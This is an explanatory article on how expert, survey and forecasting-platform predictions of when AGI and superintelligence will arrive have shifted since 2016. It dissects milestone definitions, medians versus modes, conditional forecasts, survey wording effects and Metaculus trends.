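# How expert and public expectations of when superintelligence will arrive change over time

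## What a forecast of superintelligence says

Superintelligence means artificial intelligence (AI) much better than the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. Nobody has built such a system, but researchers, company heads, professional forecasters and members of the public have predicted when it, or lesser milestones, will arrive. People in the field call these forecasts timelines. Since 2016, some of the predicted dates have moved by decades. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, by 80,000 Hours, reviewed forecasts from five kinds of expert. Every group had shortened its estimates in recent years, and none of the forecasts seemed especially reliable.

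Forecasts made at about the same time also differ widely. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI would probably be able to take over AI research at some point in 2027. That spring, the Forecasting Research Institute had reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) that a large panel of AI experts gave a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people across most intellectual work. Part of this 23-year gap comes from disagreement about AI, and the rest from the two groups forecasting different things under different assumptions.

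### The milestones

Lifland and his colleagues belong to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has largely stopped using the term AGI and instead forecasts when a series of narrower milestones will be reached. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines most of them. The table lists these milestones alongside those that other forecasters use, roughly from least to most demanding.

| Milestone | What has to be true | Source of the wording |
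|---|---|---|
| Automated coder (AC) | AI can do all the coding at a company that is trying to build AGI | AI Futures Project |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | AI can do all of AI research, including choosing and interpreting experiments as well as the best human researcher | AI Futures Project |
| AGI, in the expert panel's version | A system on the market outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | Forecasting Research Institute |
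| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | AI Futures Project |
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Surveys of AI researchers |
| Full automation of labour | Machines could take over every human occupation entirely | Surveys of AI researchers |
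| Superintelligence | At virtually all cognitive tasks, AI exceeds the best humans by twice the margin by which they exceed the median professional | AI Futures Project |

For the last definition, the AI Futures Project measures the margins in standard deviations. If the best people at a task are three standard deviations above the median professional, a superintelligence is nine above.

The order is only rough. HLMI covers physical work, which TED-AI and superintelligence leave out, so a superintelligence could in principle arrive before a machine that fixes pipes more cheaply than a plumber. Transformative AI, another common milestone, is defined by its effects, so it has no fixed place in the table. In a well-known 2020 forecast, the researcher Ajeya Cotra used the term for AI with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution. A system well short of TED-AI might have that impact, or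 the impact might come years after TED-AI arrives.

Two people can therefore agree about the technology and still give dates decades apart. Suppose two engineers both expect AI to take over AI research in 2029, to match top experts at desk work in 2031, and to be able to do every job in 2080. If a reporter asks one of them when AI will take over AI research and the other when it will be able to do every job, their answers will be 51 years apart.

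The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics with a median forecast of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of all occupations. On paper, the later milestone demands no more than the earlier one, since an occupation is a set of tasks and a machine that can do every task can do every job. The wording alone seems to have moved the answer by 69 years, which is a reason to be cautious about treating either date as the field's considered opinion.

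AGI is the most troublesome term, because nearly everyone uses it but few mean the same thing by it. The Forecasting Research Institute gave two definitions in one post. The main text uses the 90th-percentile test in the table, while a footnote sets a higher bar, requiring a commercial system to outperform "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Older forecasts by Samotsvety Forecasting, a group of practised forecasters, used the FTX Foundation's definition, which was a transformation as profound as the one that cheap AI substitutes for all human labour would bring. That is closer to transformative AI than to the panel's definition of AGI.

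The philosopher Toby Ord, in *broad timelines*, thinks a vague definition of AGI can still be useful. He compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside: climbers can plan for walking through it, though none of them could point to the step at which they entered. His own threshold is AI that could take over from humanity if its aims were wrong, or that has doubled the pace of technological progress. A reader objected that people will argue for years over whether AI has crossed that line too. Ord agreed that the threshold is vague but defended it by pointing to the problems with a crisp test, such as AI able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs. With that test, forecasters have to guess about the final 1%, some of which may stay with humans for reasons of legal responsibility, and planners would learn little from it about how long remains to make AI safe.

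Ord seems to be right for planning, but the objection is stronger for tracking how forecasts change, because nobody can tell whether a person has revised a forecast if the definition of the event is not fixed.

### A spread of dates

A complete timeline is a probability distribution that gives the chance of the milestone arriving in each year and the chance that it never arrives. The single date in a headline is one number taken from that distribution. Here is an invented forecast for some milestone, dated the end of 2026.

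| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Chance of arrival by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 5% | 5% |
| 2028 | 9% | 14% |
| 2029 | 12% | 26% |
| 2030 | 10% | 36% |
| 2031 | 8% | 44% |
| 2032 | 6% | 50% |
| 2033–2040 | 20% | 70% |
| 2041–2060 | 14% | 84% |
| 2061–2080 | 6% | 90% |
| After 2080, or never | 10% | – |

The mode, or modal date, is the single most likely year, here 2029. The median is the date by which the forecaster sees a 50% chance of arrival, here the end of 2032. The 10th percentile, the date by which the chance reaches 10%, falls during 2028, and the 90th falls at the end of 2080. The milestone has not arrived yet, so it cannot arrive much earlier than the median, but it could arrive much later. This gives the distribution a long right tail and puts the mode before the median. The forecaster could truthfully say both that 2029 is the most likely year and that the milestone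 will probably not arrive before 2032.

Real timelines have this shape, and it is often more extreme. In December 2025 Eli Lifland put his 10th percentile for an automated coder in mid-2027, his median in mid-2032 and his 90th percentile in 2085. The first gap is five years and the second is more than fifty. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo is known for short timelines, but someone with his beliefs would still have to prepare for several quite different worlds. Kokotajlo's distribution gives transformative AI a 28% chance of arriving in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after, and 24% later still, according to a calculation that a reader quotes in the discussion of Ord's essay.

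Newspapers have misreported a change in AI forecasts by confusing the mode with the median. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own research in 2027. That year was the authors' modal date, but Kokotajlo's median for AGI was then 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. When the group released a new model that winter, several newspapers compared the old mode with the new model's output and reported a long delay. Some also mistook the default setting on the project's website for Kokotajlo's opinion, although it used Lifland's estimates. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists these errors.

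HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), a Romanian report based on The Guardian's, says the forecast for autonomous coding moved from 2027 to the early 2030s and gives 2034 as the new horizon for superintelligence. The 2027 and 2034 dates refer to different milestones, so the seven years between them don't measure a delay in either. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to December 2030.

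### Date, distance and definition

News reports that experts now expect AI "sooner" can refer to a change in the predicted date, in the number of years from the forecast to that date, or in the definition of the milestone, and these can change independently.

If a forecaster said "2045" in 2020 and still says "2045" today, in 2026, the expected wait has shrunk from 25 years to 19. A headline that superintelligence is now six years closer would be true, even though the forecaster has not changed their mind. A forecaster who said "in 25 years" in 2020 and says the same today has moved their predicted date from 2045 to 2051.

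The definition of AGI can also change. Suppose that in 2020 the first forecaster used the term to mean a fluent conversational machine, and now uses it to mean one that outperforms most professionals in every desk occupation. Even if the date is the same, the forecast has changed a lot, because the forecaster now expects the harder achievement by the year once given for the easier one.

Some real forecasters fit these patterns. According to the AI Futures Project, the inventor Ray Kurzweil said in 1999 that AI would reach human level by 2029 and has kept to that year ever since, so the time remaining in his forecast has fallen from 30 years to 3. Since 2001, Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, has likewise given a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028. The roboticist Hans Moravec, however, revised his forecast. In 1988 he expected human-level AI on supercomputers by 2010,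 which was 22 years away, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040, which was 41 years away.

If years pass without the milestone or other relevant news, though, a forecast's median date should move later rather than stay fixed. In the invented forecast in the table, if 2029 ends without either, the forecaster must remove the 26% assigned to 2027 to 2029 and scale up the rest. The new median is the point where the old running total reaches 63%, which falls early in 2038. The median is now more than five years later, and the remaining wait has grown from six years to about eight.

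The same logic applies to the "2045" forecaster. If in 2020 this person saw any chance of superintelligence arriving before 2026, the years without it should have moved their median slightly later. If the median is still 2045, something else, presumably faster progress, offset that shift.

Changes of definition are harder to spot because the label often stays the same. In the AI Futures Project's earlier work, an SAR had to match a company's best researchers if they worked 30 times faster and there were 30 times as many of them. In the 2025 model, it only has to match the best researchers. A forecaster could move the date of "SAR" earlier just by adopting the new definition.

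Kokotajlo's personal record, which the AI Futures Project assembled into one series of AGI medians, has the same weakness. The entry for early 2020, which is 2050, is based on his estimate for HLMI. The entry for November 2020, which is 2030, is based on his estimate for a "point of no return", after which people can no longer change how things turn out. He may well have changed his mind sharply that year, but a point of no return could come before HLMI, so some of the apparent twenty-year drop may be due to the two estimates being for different events.

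### Forecasts with conditions

Many timelines are conditional. Lifland and colleagues forecast an SAR in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". The panel's median of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. People who repeat the dates tend to drop these conditions, which changes the forecast's meaning.

The effect of the first clause depends on how likely a slowdown is. Suppose a forecaster sees a 30% chance that governments or companies will slow down, and gives an SAR a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 if nobody does and a 10% chance if they do. The overall chance is then 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10%, or 45%. The forecaster can consistently say that the SAR will probably arrive by the end of 2027 if nobody slows down, but probably won't once the chance of a slowdown is included.

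This kind of condition also makes a forecast hard to score. Lifland and colleagues published theirs partly to argue for a pause in frontier AI development. If companies or governments pause and 2027 passes without an SAR, the forecast will not have failed, because its condition did not hold.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave dates under a different condition, that AGI arrives before 2100. The institute first asked the experts how likely that was, and the median answer was 80%. It then asked them for the year, assuming AGI does arrive by 2100. The median answer was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Quoting 2050 alone leaves out the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century. Multiplying the conditional chances by 0.8 accounts for it, giving about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the panel's unconditional median in the late 2050s.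 These figures are approximate, since medians of separate answers need not combine into any one expert's view.

The experts were forecasting when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and people may take some time to agree. Questions of this form are easy to misreport. According to the discussion below *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the panel, the Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after critics found an error in how it had presented an earlier question of this form.

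Other forecasts assume that no catastrophe, such as a nuclear war, comes first. Samotsvety Forecasting made that assumption for some questions but not for others in the same document, so its percentages may not be directly comparable.

These differences explain only part of the gap between 2027 and 2050. Lifland and colleagues also gave a 35–65% chance that TED-AI arrives before 2028, while the panel's experts gave their AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by 2039. TED-AI must be at least as skilled as the panel's AGI, though its definition has no price limit and does not require a majority to recognise it. A deliberate slowdown does not explain the remaining gap either, unless the experts thought one was very likely and would be very long.

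Timing explains some of the remaining difference. The panel answered in April and May, while the 2027 forecast relied heavily on a report published in the autumn about the pace of progress at the AI company Anthropic. But people who had read that report still disagreed. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the shift towards earlier dates was in the right direction but still put the chance of an SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

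## What surveys of AI researchers have shown since 2016

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has the longest record of AI researchers' timelines. Since 2016 it has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times, asking people who publish at leading AI conferences almost identical questions each time. The latest survey ran in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

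In each survey, AI Impacts has asked researchers when they expect high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which is about tasks, and the full automation of labour, which is about occupations.

| Answers given | Researchers | Recruited from | 50% year for HLMI | 50% year for full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | Two conferences | 2061 | 2116 (unpooled) |
| 2022 | 738 | Two conferences | 2059 | 2164 |
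| October 2023 | 2,778 | Five conferences and a journal | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | Five conferences and a journal | 2042 | 2098 |

The HLMI dates come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the latest wave. The paper on the 2023 wave, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues (2024), puts the 2022 figure at 2060 instead. That looks like rounding, since AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives a wait of 36.6 years from summer 2022. The 2016 date for full automation is not strictly comparable with the ones below it, because it is the median answer, 100 years, from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), whereas the later dates come from pooled curves.

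Between 2016 and 2024, the expected date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 19 years earlier. Because eight years also passed, the expected wait fell by 27 years, from 45 to 18. Nearly all of the change in the date came after 2022.

HLMI requires less intellectual ability than superintelligence, and respondents did not expect superintelligence to follow it immediately. In 2022 the median respondent gave a 60% chance that, within 30 years of HLMI, machines would be "vastly better than humans at all professions". On that view, someone who expected HLMI in 2059 would have expected something like superintelligence by 2089. In 2016 AI Impacts and its collaborators also asked about the intelligence explosion argument, which holds that AI will cause a burst of very fast progress by improving AI. Half of those respondents gave the argument a 40% chance or less of being broadly correct.

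Estimates of danger rose as the latest revision brought the expected date nearer. According to Portfolio, the median chance that respondents gave to AI causing human extinction, or a similarly lasting and severe loss of human power, rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. But when AI Impacts asked which global pace of development would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster one, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. The share choosing "much slower" grew from 5% to 9%. Because the two averages come from different groups, they cannot show whether the nearer date caused the extra worry.

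### Who answers

In 2023 AI Impacts emailed 18,459 working addresses and 15% of the recipients replied, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The following year it emailed 19,874 and 10% replied. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which cut the number of replies from 2,052 to 1,580. The response rate was somewhat higher in 2016 than in either of these years.

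When nine in ten people don't reply to a survey, those who do may be unrepresentative. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, warns that surveys of this kind may attract researchers who are optimistic about what AI can do. Grace responds to several such concerns in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The 2023 invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", and AI Impacts paid people to take part and looked up the backgrounds of many who did not reply. People who took their first degree in Asia replied at 84% of the average rate and tended to expect HLMI earlier. A more representative sample would therefore have given a slightly earlier date, whereas the review's warning suggests it would have given a later one.

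The 2024 wave probably also under-represents staff at frontier AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its list. If those researchers share their employers' expectations of fast progress, the survey's dates are again too late.

### How the wording moves the answer

AI Impacts randomly assigns respondents different versions of its questions, so a large difference between the answers to two versions must come from the questions rather than from who received them. Two such differences recur across its surveys.

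Researchers expect the automation of all occupations to come much later than machines that can do every task. The gap between the two forecasts was 69 years in 2023 and still 56 years in 2024, and the survey team does not know why it is so large. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis of the 2023 data, Adamczewski (2024) points out that the questions differ in more than their definitions. Only the question about tasks (HLMI) tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, and respondents reach the question about full automation after estimating when several particular occupations will be automated. Thinking about a specific job, such as a surgeon's, may well make "all occupations" seem more daunting than "every task", though that is a guess.

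The other difference is the form of the answer. AI Impacts asks half of the respondents how many years it will take for the milestone to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% probability. It asks the other half how likely the milestone is within each of three periods. Answers to the two forms, called fixed probabilities and fixed years, should trace the same curve. The table gives the median answers from 2023.

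| Question | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | – |
| Chance within 50 years | – | 10% |

Respondents asked for the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance of arriving answered 2043, 20 years away. Those asked for the probability of HLMI within a given number of years gave only 30% for 2043 and did not give 50% until 2063. The form of the question alone therefore moved the median answer by two decades. The effect is at least as strong for occupations. Half of the sample gave a 10% chance after 40 years and a 50% chance after 70, while the other half still gave only 10% after 50.

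The published date of 2047 combines answers to the two forms of the question, and few respondents can have firmly believed in that date. Adamczewski notes that a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" instead of saying that experts disagree. Respondents did also disagree with each other. Among those who gave a probability of HLMI within 20 years, the 15th-percentile answer was 4% and the 85th was 75%.

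### From individual answers to a headline year

Each respondent gives three points rather than a full curve. In the 2023 paper, the analysts combined about 1,700 of these sets into one forecast for HLMI as follows.

They first fitted a smooth curve to each person's points, showing the chance of arrival by every future year. The curves were gamma distributions, which have two adjustable numbers. Such a curve can pass exactly through two points but usually not three, so some of the fits were poor. For example, one respondent put a 90% chance on a milestone arriving within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%.

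They then averaged the curves, taking the mean of all respondents' probabilities for each year. The headline date is the year in which that mean reaches 50%.

Respondents' forecasts can also be combined using the median instead of the mean. Suppose five respondents put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 1%, 5%, 10%, 60% and 90%. The median is 10%, but the two high answers raise the mean to 33%. Suppose the same five put the chance by 2100 at 30%, 90%, 95%, 99% and 100%. The median is 95%, but the one low answer reduces the mean to 83%. The mean therefore gives higher probabilities than the median for early dates and lower ones for late dates, a pattern Adamczewski found for every milestone he examined.

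Averaging respondents' years instead of their probabilities works badly because a few people give enormous numbers. The mean wait for a 50% chance was 1,310 years for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and about 784,000 years for full automation.

Adamczewski reran the analysis of the 2023 data with three changes. He used flexible curves that pass through all three of a respondent's points, took the median instead of the mean, and combined the task and occupation answers with equal weight.

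| Treatment of the 2023 answers | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks only, gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations only, gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both combined, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(The 2110 in the second row is his recalculation of the date published as 2116.)

His main estimate is 26 years later than the commonly cited one, almost entirely because he included the answers about occupations, which the commonly cited estimate leaves out. When he analyzed the two milestones separately, his methods gave median years very close to the published ones. The choice of curve made little difference, and the choice between mean and median mattered mainly at the extremes, where using the mean moved the 80% date for occupations to 2843.

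Adamczewski's version isn't obviously better. He has only moderate confidence in combining the two milestones, and very low confidence that the median improves on the mean. But he makes a good case that the usual headline is selective. He checked 20 works that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported either date. Six gave only the earlier HLMI date, and one gave both. AI Impacts had contributed to this habit in 2022 by publishing the HLMI date before it had analysed the occupation answers, though it warned at the time that this made its figure low.

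### Asking the same people again

Each wave of the Expert Survey uses a new sample, so a change in the median forecast could mean that researchers have changed their minds or that different people now work in the field. For example, if 60 researchers expect HLMI in 2080 and 40 expect it in 2040, the median is 2080. If 50 newcomers who all expect 2040 then join the field, the median drops to 2040, although nobody has revised their forecast. Surveying the original 100 again would show no change.

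*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang et al., 2022) reported the first survey on AI timelines to question the same people twice. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues surveyed a new group of machine-learning researchers and people who had answered in 2016. The new group's 50% year was 2060, almost the same as the 2016 result. Among those who answered twice, the 50% year moved from 2062 to 2076.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that forecasts had been stable. The fresh sample fits that conclusion, although it was asked about "human-level" machine intelligence and the 2016 survey asked about "high-level" machine intelligence (HLMI). The repeat sample fits less well, because its median moved 14 years later. Three years without HLMI would justify only a small shift, since hardly anyone in 2016 had given it much chance of arriving by 2019. The larger shift suggests that these respondents had become more sceptical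 or that the group was too small to give a steady median. The group included only people who had answered in 2016 and were willing to answer again, so it had at most 352 members.

The same survey found that expectations for nearer milestones had moved earlier instead. The 2019 respondents expected AI to assemble any LEGO set and compose a Top-40 hit sooner than the 2016 respondents had. Researchers can evidently see faster progress on particular tasks without expecting machines to do everything sooner.

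A repeat sample leaves out everyone who has joined the field since the first survey, so ideally a survey would include both a repeat sample and a fresh one. The Expert Survey figures for 2022, 2023 and 2024 all compare one fresh sample with another, so differences between them reflect both researchers changing their minds and changes in who is in the field, in unknown proportions.

### Which changes are real

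The effects of wording, at 20 and 69 years, are larger than any change in the HLMI date over the survey's eight years, so the survey is a poor guide to the actual year. It is a better guide to how expectations have changed, because a bias that stays the same in every wave cancels out in comparisons between waves.

The drop between 2022 and 2023 is the best supported. The HLMI date moved 12 or 13 years earlier and the date for full automation moved 48 years earlier. The questions were nearly identical and the method of fitting and averaging was the same, so neither wording nor pooling can explain the change. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released in the 14 months between the two waves, which gave researchers an obvious reason to revise their forecasts. Sampling might also explain some of the drop, because AI Impacts expanded from two conferences to six venues in 2023, and the new ones may have brought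 in more people from groups that expect AI early. The raw answers, which involve no curve-fitting, also moved earlier over the longer period. In 2016 the median respondent gave full automation a 50% chance within 100 years and a 90% chance within 200. By 2023 those answers were 70 and 100 years.

The two-year change between 2016 and 2022 is too small to count as a revision. The five-year change between 2023 and 2024 is harder to judge. It may reflect a real shift in opinion, because the date for full automation also moved 18 years earlier and the survey drew on the same venues. But the response rate fell by a third, and a different mix of respondents could easily produce a five-year change. In 2019, the forecasts of new and repeat respondents differed by 16 years. A change in data processing is a smaller concern. AI Impacts had planned to analyse later waves with Adamczewski's code, but on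 the 2023 data his methods barely changed the median years for the separate milestones.

Even the newest of these answers date from the end of 2024, before the advances of 2025 and 2026. AI Impacts published them 21 months later, so a headline from September 2026 that researchers "now" expect HLMI in 2042 describes what they thought before those advances.

### Polls about superintelligence itself

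In March 2016, Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, asked 193 fellows of the American Association for AI (AAAI) in a single question when we would achieve superintelligence. Fellowship is an honour for long and significant contributions to the field. He used the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 fellows (41%) replied. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% (six people) chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% said never.

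Etzioni presented the result as a sign that most experts did not see AI as much of a threat. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, disagreed in a reply written with Allan Dafoe. Russell was himself one of the fellows who chose "more than 25 years", and a person can expect superintelligence in 40 years and still be worried about it today. The category also has no upper limit, so it groups people expecting superintelligence in 2045 with those expecting it in 2500. The poll does show that more than nine in ten respondents thought superintelligence would come after early 2041 or not at all.

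Cybernews, a technology news outlet, polled 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the results, Cybernews defined superintelligence as a system that considerably surpasses the best human experts across a wide range of intellectual fields. Of those who answered, 5.9% thought such a system already existed, 20.6% expected one in six to ten years and 12.7% thought it might take more than 25. Respondents expected AGI much sooner, with 22.3% saying it had already arrived and another 43.7% expecting it within five years. Cybernews defined AGI as AI that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training.

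More than half of the same researchers said that AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, and Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 69.6% said so of superintelligence. Anyone who expects AGI within five years and thinks it needs a breakthrough must also expect the breakthrough within that time.

Nobody in Etzioni's survey expected superintelligence within a decade, while ten years later at least a quarter of Cybernews's respondents expected it within a decade or believed it was already here. The comparison is weak evidence that opinion has changed. Etzioni polled eminent fellows, while Cybernews accepted researchers who had contributed to a paper on AI or machine learning, including preprints that no other specialist had reviewed. Cybernews also asked about surpassing experts in "a wide range" of fields, which is an easier test than surpassing them in practically every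 field. Its sample was small, with only about six people making up the 5.9%. Even if Cybernews had drawn its 103 researchers at random, the margin of error on the 22.3% would be about eight percentage points either way.

The timing may also have affected the results, because Cybernews ran its poll a month after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, publicly resigned, warning that AI might wipe out humanity before the end of the decade. Much of the coverage, including Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, led with the finding that more than half of the researchers wanted to slow or stop frontier development. In AI Impacts' larger survey two years earlier, 34% preferred a slower pace. Opinion may have shifted toward slowing down between the two surveys, but Cybernews offered different options to a different kind of sample, and it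 has no earlier poll of its own for comparison.

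## How forecasting platforms and expert panels have moved

Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts, has tracked AGI continuously since 2020, so it can show changes between surveys. It runs two questions, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), which opened in January, and *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), which opened in August.

Each Metaculus forecaster enters a probability distribution over dates and can revise it at any time. Metaculus averages everyone's latest distributions, giving newer ones more weight, and publishes the median of the result as its Community Prediction. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* calls this a "wisdom of crowds" method because it pools all the site's forecasters, whatever their record. Because of the weighting, a fairly small number of active forecasters can move the median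 even if most others never return to the question.

### The conditions

Both questions require a single unified system to pass four tests. The table compares them with a similar question from a 2022 forecasting tournament.

| Type of test | Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | General AI (Metaculus) | Advanced AI (2022 tournament) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Silver Prize, a former chatbot contest | Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio | Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test |
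| Language and knowledge | Score 90% on sentences that test whether a reader knows what a pronoun refers to | Average 90% on exam questions from many fields, with at least 75% in each | Answer questions well across diverse fields |
| Mathematics or programming | Match the 75th percentile of students on SAT mathematics, after training on fewer than ten SAT papers | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt | Do well on the same kind of programming problems |
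| Game or physical task | Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* in under 100 hours of play | Assemble a complicated model car from the instructions | Learn *Montezuma's Revenge* in the equivalent of 100 hours or less |

In a Turing test, a judge talks with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. In the adversarial version, the judge deliberately tries to expose the machine.

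80,000 Hours argues that the general AI question is too strict in requiring a system to assemble a model car, because robotics lags behind the rest of AI and a system could transform office work without being able to do physical work. It also considers the question too lenient, because the question doesn't test whether a system can work independently for long periods or have original scientific ideas, so a system could pass all four tests and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

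### The two series

*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines* (Hadshar, 2023) reports both medians as of 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. The table lists them in sequence with other readings.

| Date of reading | Median for weakly general AI | Median for general AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | – | About 50 years away | 80,000 Hours |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | Hadshar |
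| 22 February 2025 | October 2027 | April 2030 | Metaculus |
| 18 July 2025 | May 2027 | – | Metaculus |
| 9 August 2025 | – | July 2032 | Metaculus |
| 31 August 2025 | April 2027 | – | Metaculus |
| 30 October 2025 | October 2027 | – | Metaculus |
| February 2026 | – | 2033 | 80,000 Hours |
| 15 March 2026 | – | September 2032 | Metaculus |
| 26 July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 | Metaculus's list of AGI questions |

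The largest change is in the median forecast for general AI, which moved about 40 years earlier between 2020 and early 2025. It has since shifted later by two and a half years. The median for weakly general AI has stayed between April 2027 and late 2028 in every reading since 2022.

Neither milestone is superintelligence, but in February 2025 Metaculus forecasters expected the first superintelligent AI about 42 months after weakly general AI. Adding that to the median date for weakly general AI, October 2027, gives the spring of 2031, though adding medians from separate questions isn't strictly valid.

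### Why the medians moved later

Between 31 August 2025 and 26 July 2026, the median forecast date for weakly general AI moved later by 16 months, although AI was improving quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute gives an example of this improvement. On 20 April 2026, the longest software tasks that AI could complete with 80% reliability took a skilled person 1.5 hours, as measured by the evaluation group METR. By 8 May, the figure was just over three hours.

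Most of the apparent conflict comes from the passage of time. In August 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance of arrival by 9 January 2026 and a 50% chance by 19 April 2027. A straight line between those points gives about 36% by late July 2026. The question was still open then, so the passage of time alone should have moved the median to the date when the cumulative probability in the August 2025 forecast reaches 68%, some time in 2029. The actual median is earlier, in August 2028. Either the year's news led forecasters to expect an earlier arrival, or many had not yet updated their forecasts to exclude dates that had passed.

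The conditions were the same at both dates, so their strictness can't explain the move on its own, but it may explain why better benchmark scores had so little effect. Developers train current models on huge collections of web text, which almost certainly include more than ten SAT papers, so even a perfect score might not count. Companies that sell coding and office assistants have little commercial reason to teach a model *Montezuma's Revenge* in under 100 hours. A forecaster could be very impressed by a new model and still forecast a later date after realising that nobody was preparing it for these tests.

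It is unclear whether many forecasters reasoned this way. Metaculus lets users propose and vote on "key factors", but the list from October 2025 does little to settle this. A Chinese war on Taiwan had 27 votes, an AI becoming a student at an arts university in Vienna had 22, and AI agents reliably completing chains of more than 50 steps had one.

The general AI median is harder to explain. It moved later by 27 months between February and August 2025, while the weakly general median moved earlier by six months. The passage of time could explain at most about a year of the 27 months, and a general loss of confidence in AI should have moved both medians in the same direction. Robotics might explain the split, since only the general question requires it. In a comment on the blogger titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, Yarrow Bouchard noted that Metaculus forecasters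 expected a reliable, general household robot in mid-2032, which is almost exactly their date for general AI.

A change in who was forecasting might also explain the later medians. Metaculus counted 1,499 forecasters on the general question in February 2025 and 1,741 by August. It gives newer forecasts more weight, so 242 newcomers with later dates could have moved the median noticeably even if nobody else had changed their mind. It is unclear from the totals how much of the shift came from newcomers and how much from people revising their forecasts. The later medians are therefore weak evidence that forecasters had become more sceptical about AI as a whole.

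### The 2022 tournament

Metaculus forecasters are volunteers, and people interested in AI may expect superintelligence sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited a different group for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran for four months in 2022. Of the 169 participants, 80 were superforecasters, who had a record of accurate forecasts on other questions, mostly short-term ones about politics and economics. The other 89 were experts in AI, nuclear weapons, biological risks and related subjects.

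Participants worked through four stages, arguing in teams and revising their forecasts. The institute offered rewards for accuracy and prizes for good written arguments. Nobody can yet check a forecast about 2060, so for distant questions the institute used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say.

| Group | Median date for advanced AI | 90% range | Forecasters |
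|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2060 | 2035–2120 | 32–34 |
| All experts | 2046 | 2029–2097 | 23–24 |
| AI experts only | 2046 | 2029–2100 | 9 |

Hadshar judges the tournament's conditions to be harder to meet than Metaculus's conditions for weakly general AI but easier than those for general AI. On the day the tournament closed, the Metaculus medians for those milestones were 2028 and 2040. The superforecasters therefore expected the tournament's conditions to be met 20 years after Metaculus forecasters expected general AI, the harder milestone. 80,000 Hours lists the tournament's definition as the same as Metaculus's definition of general AI, but the tournament had no robotics test, so the disagreement was larger than the 20-year gap suggests.

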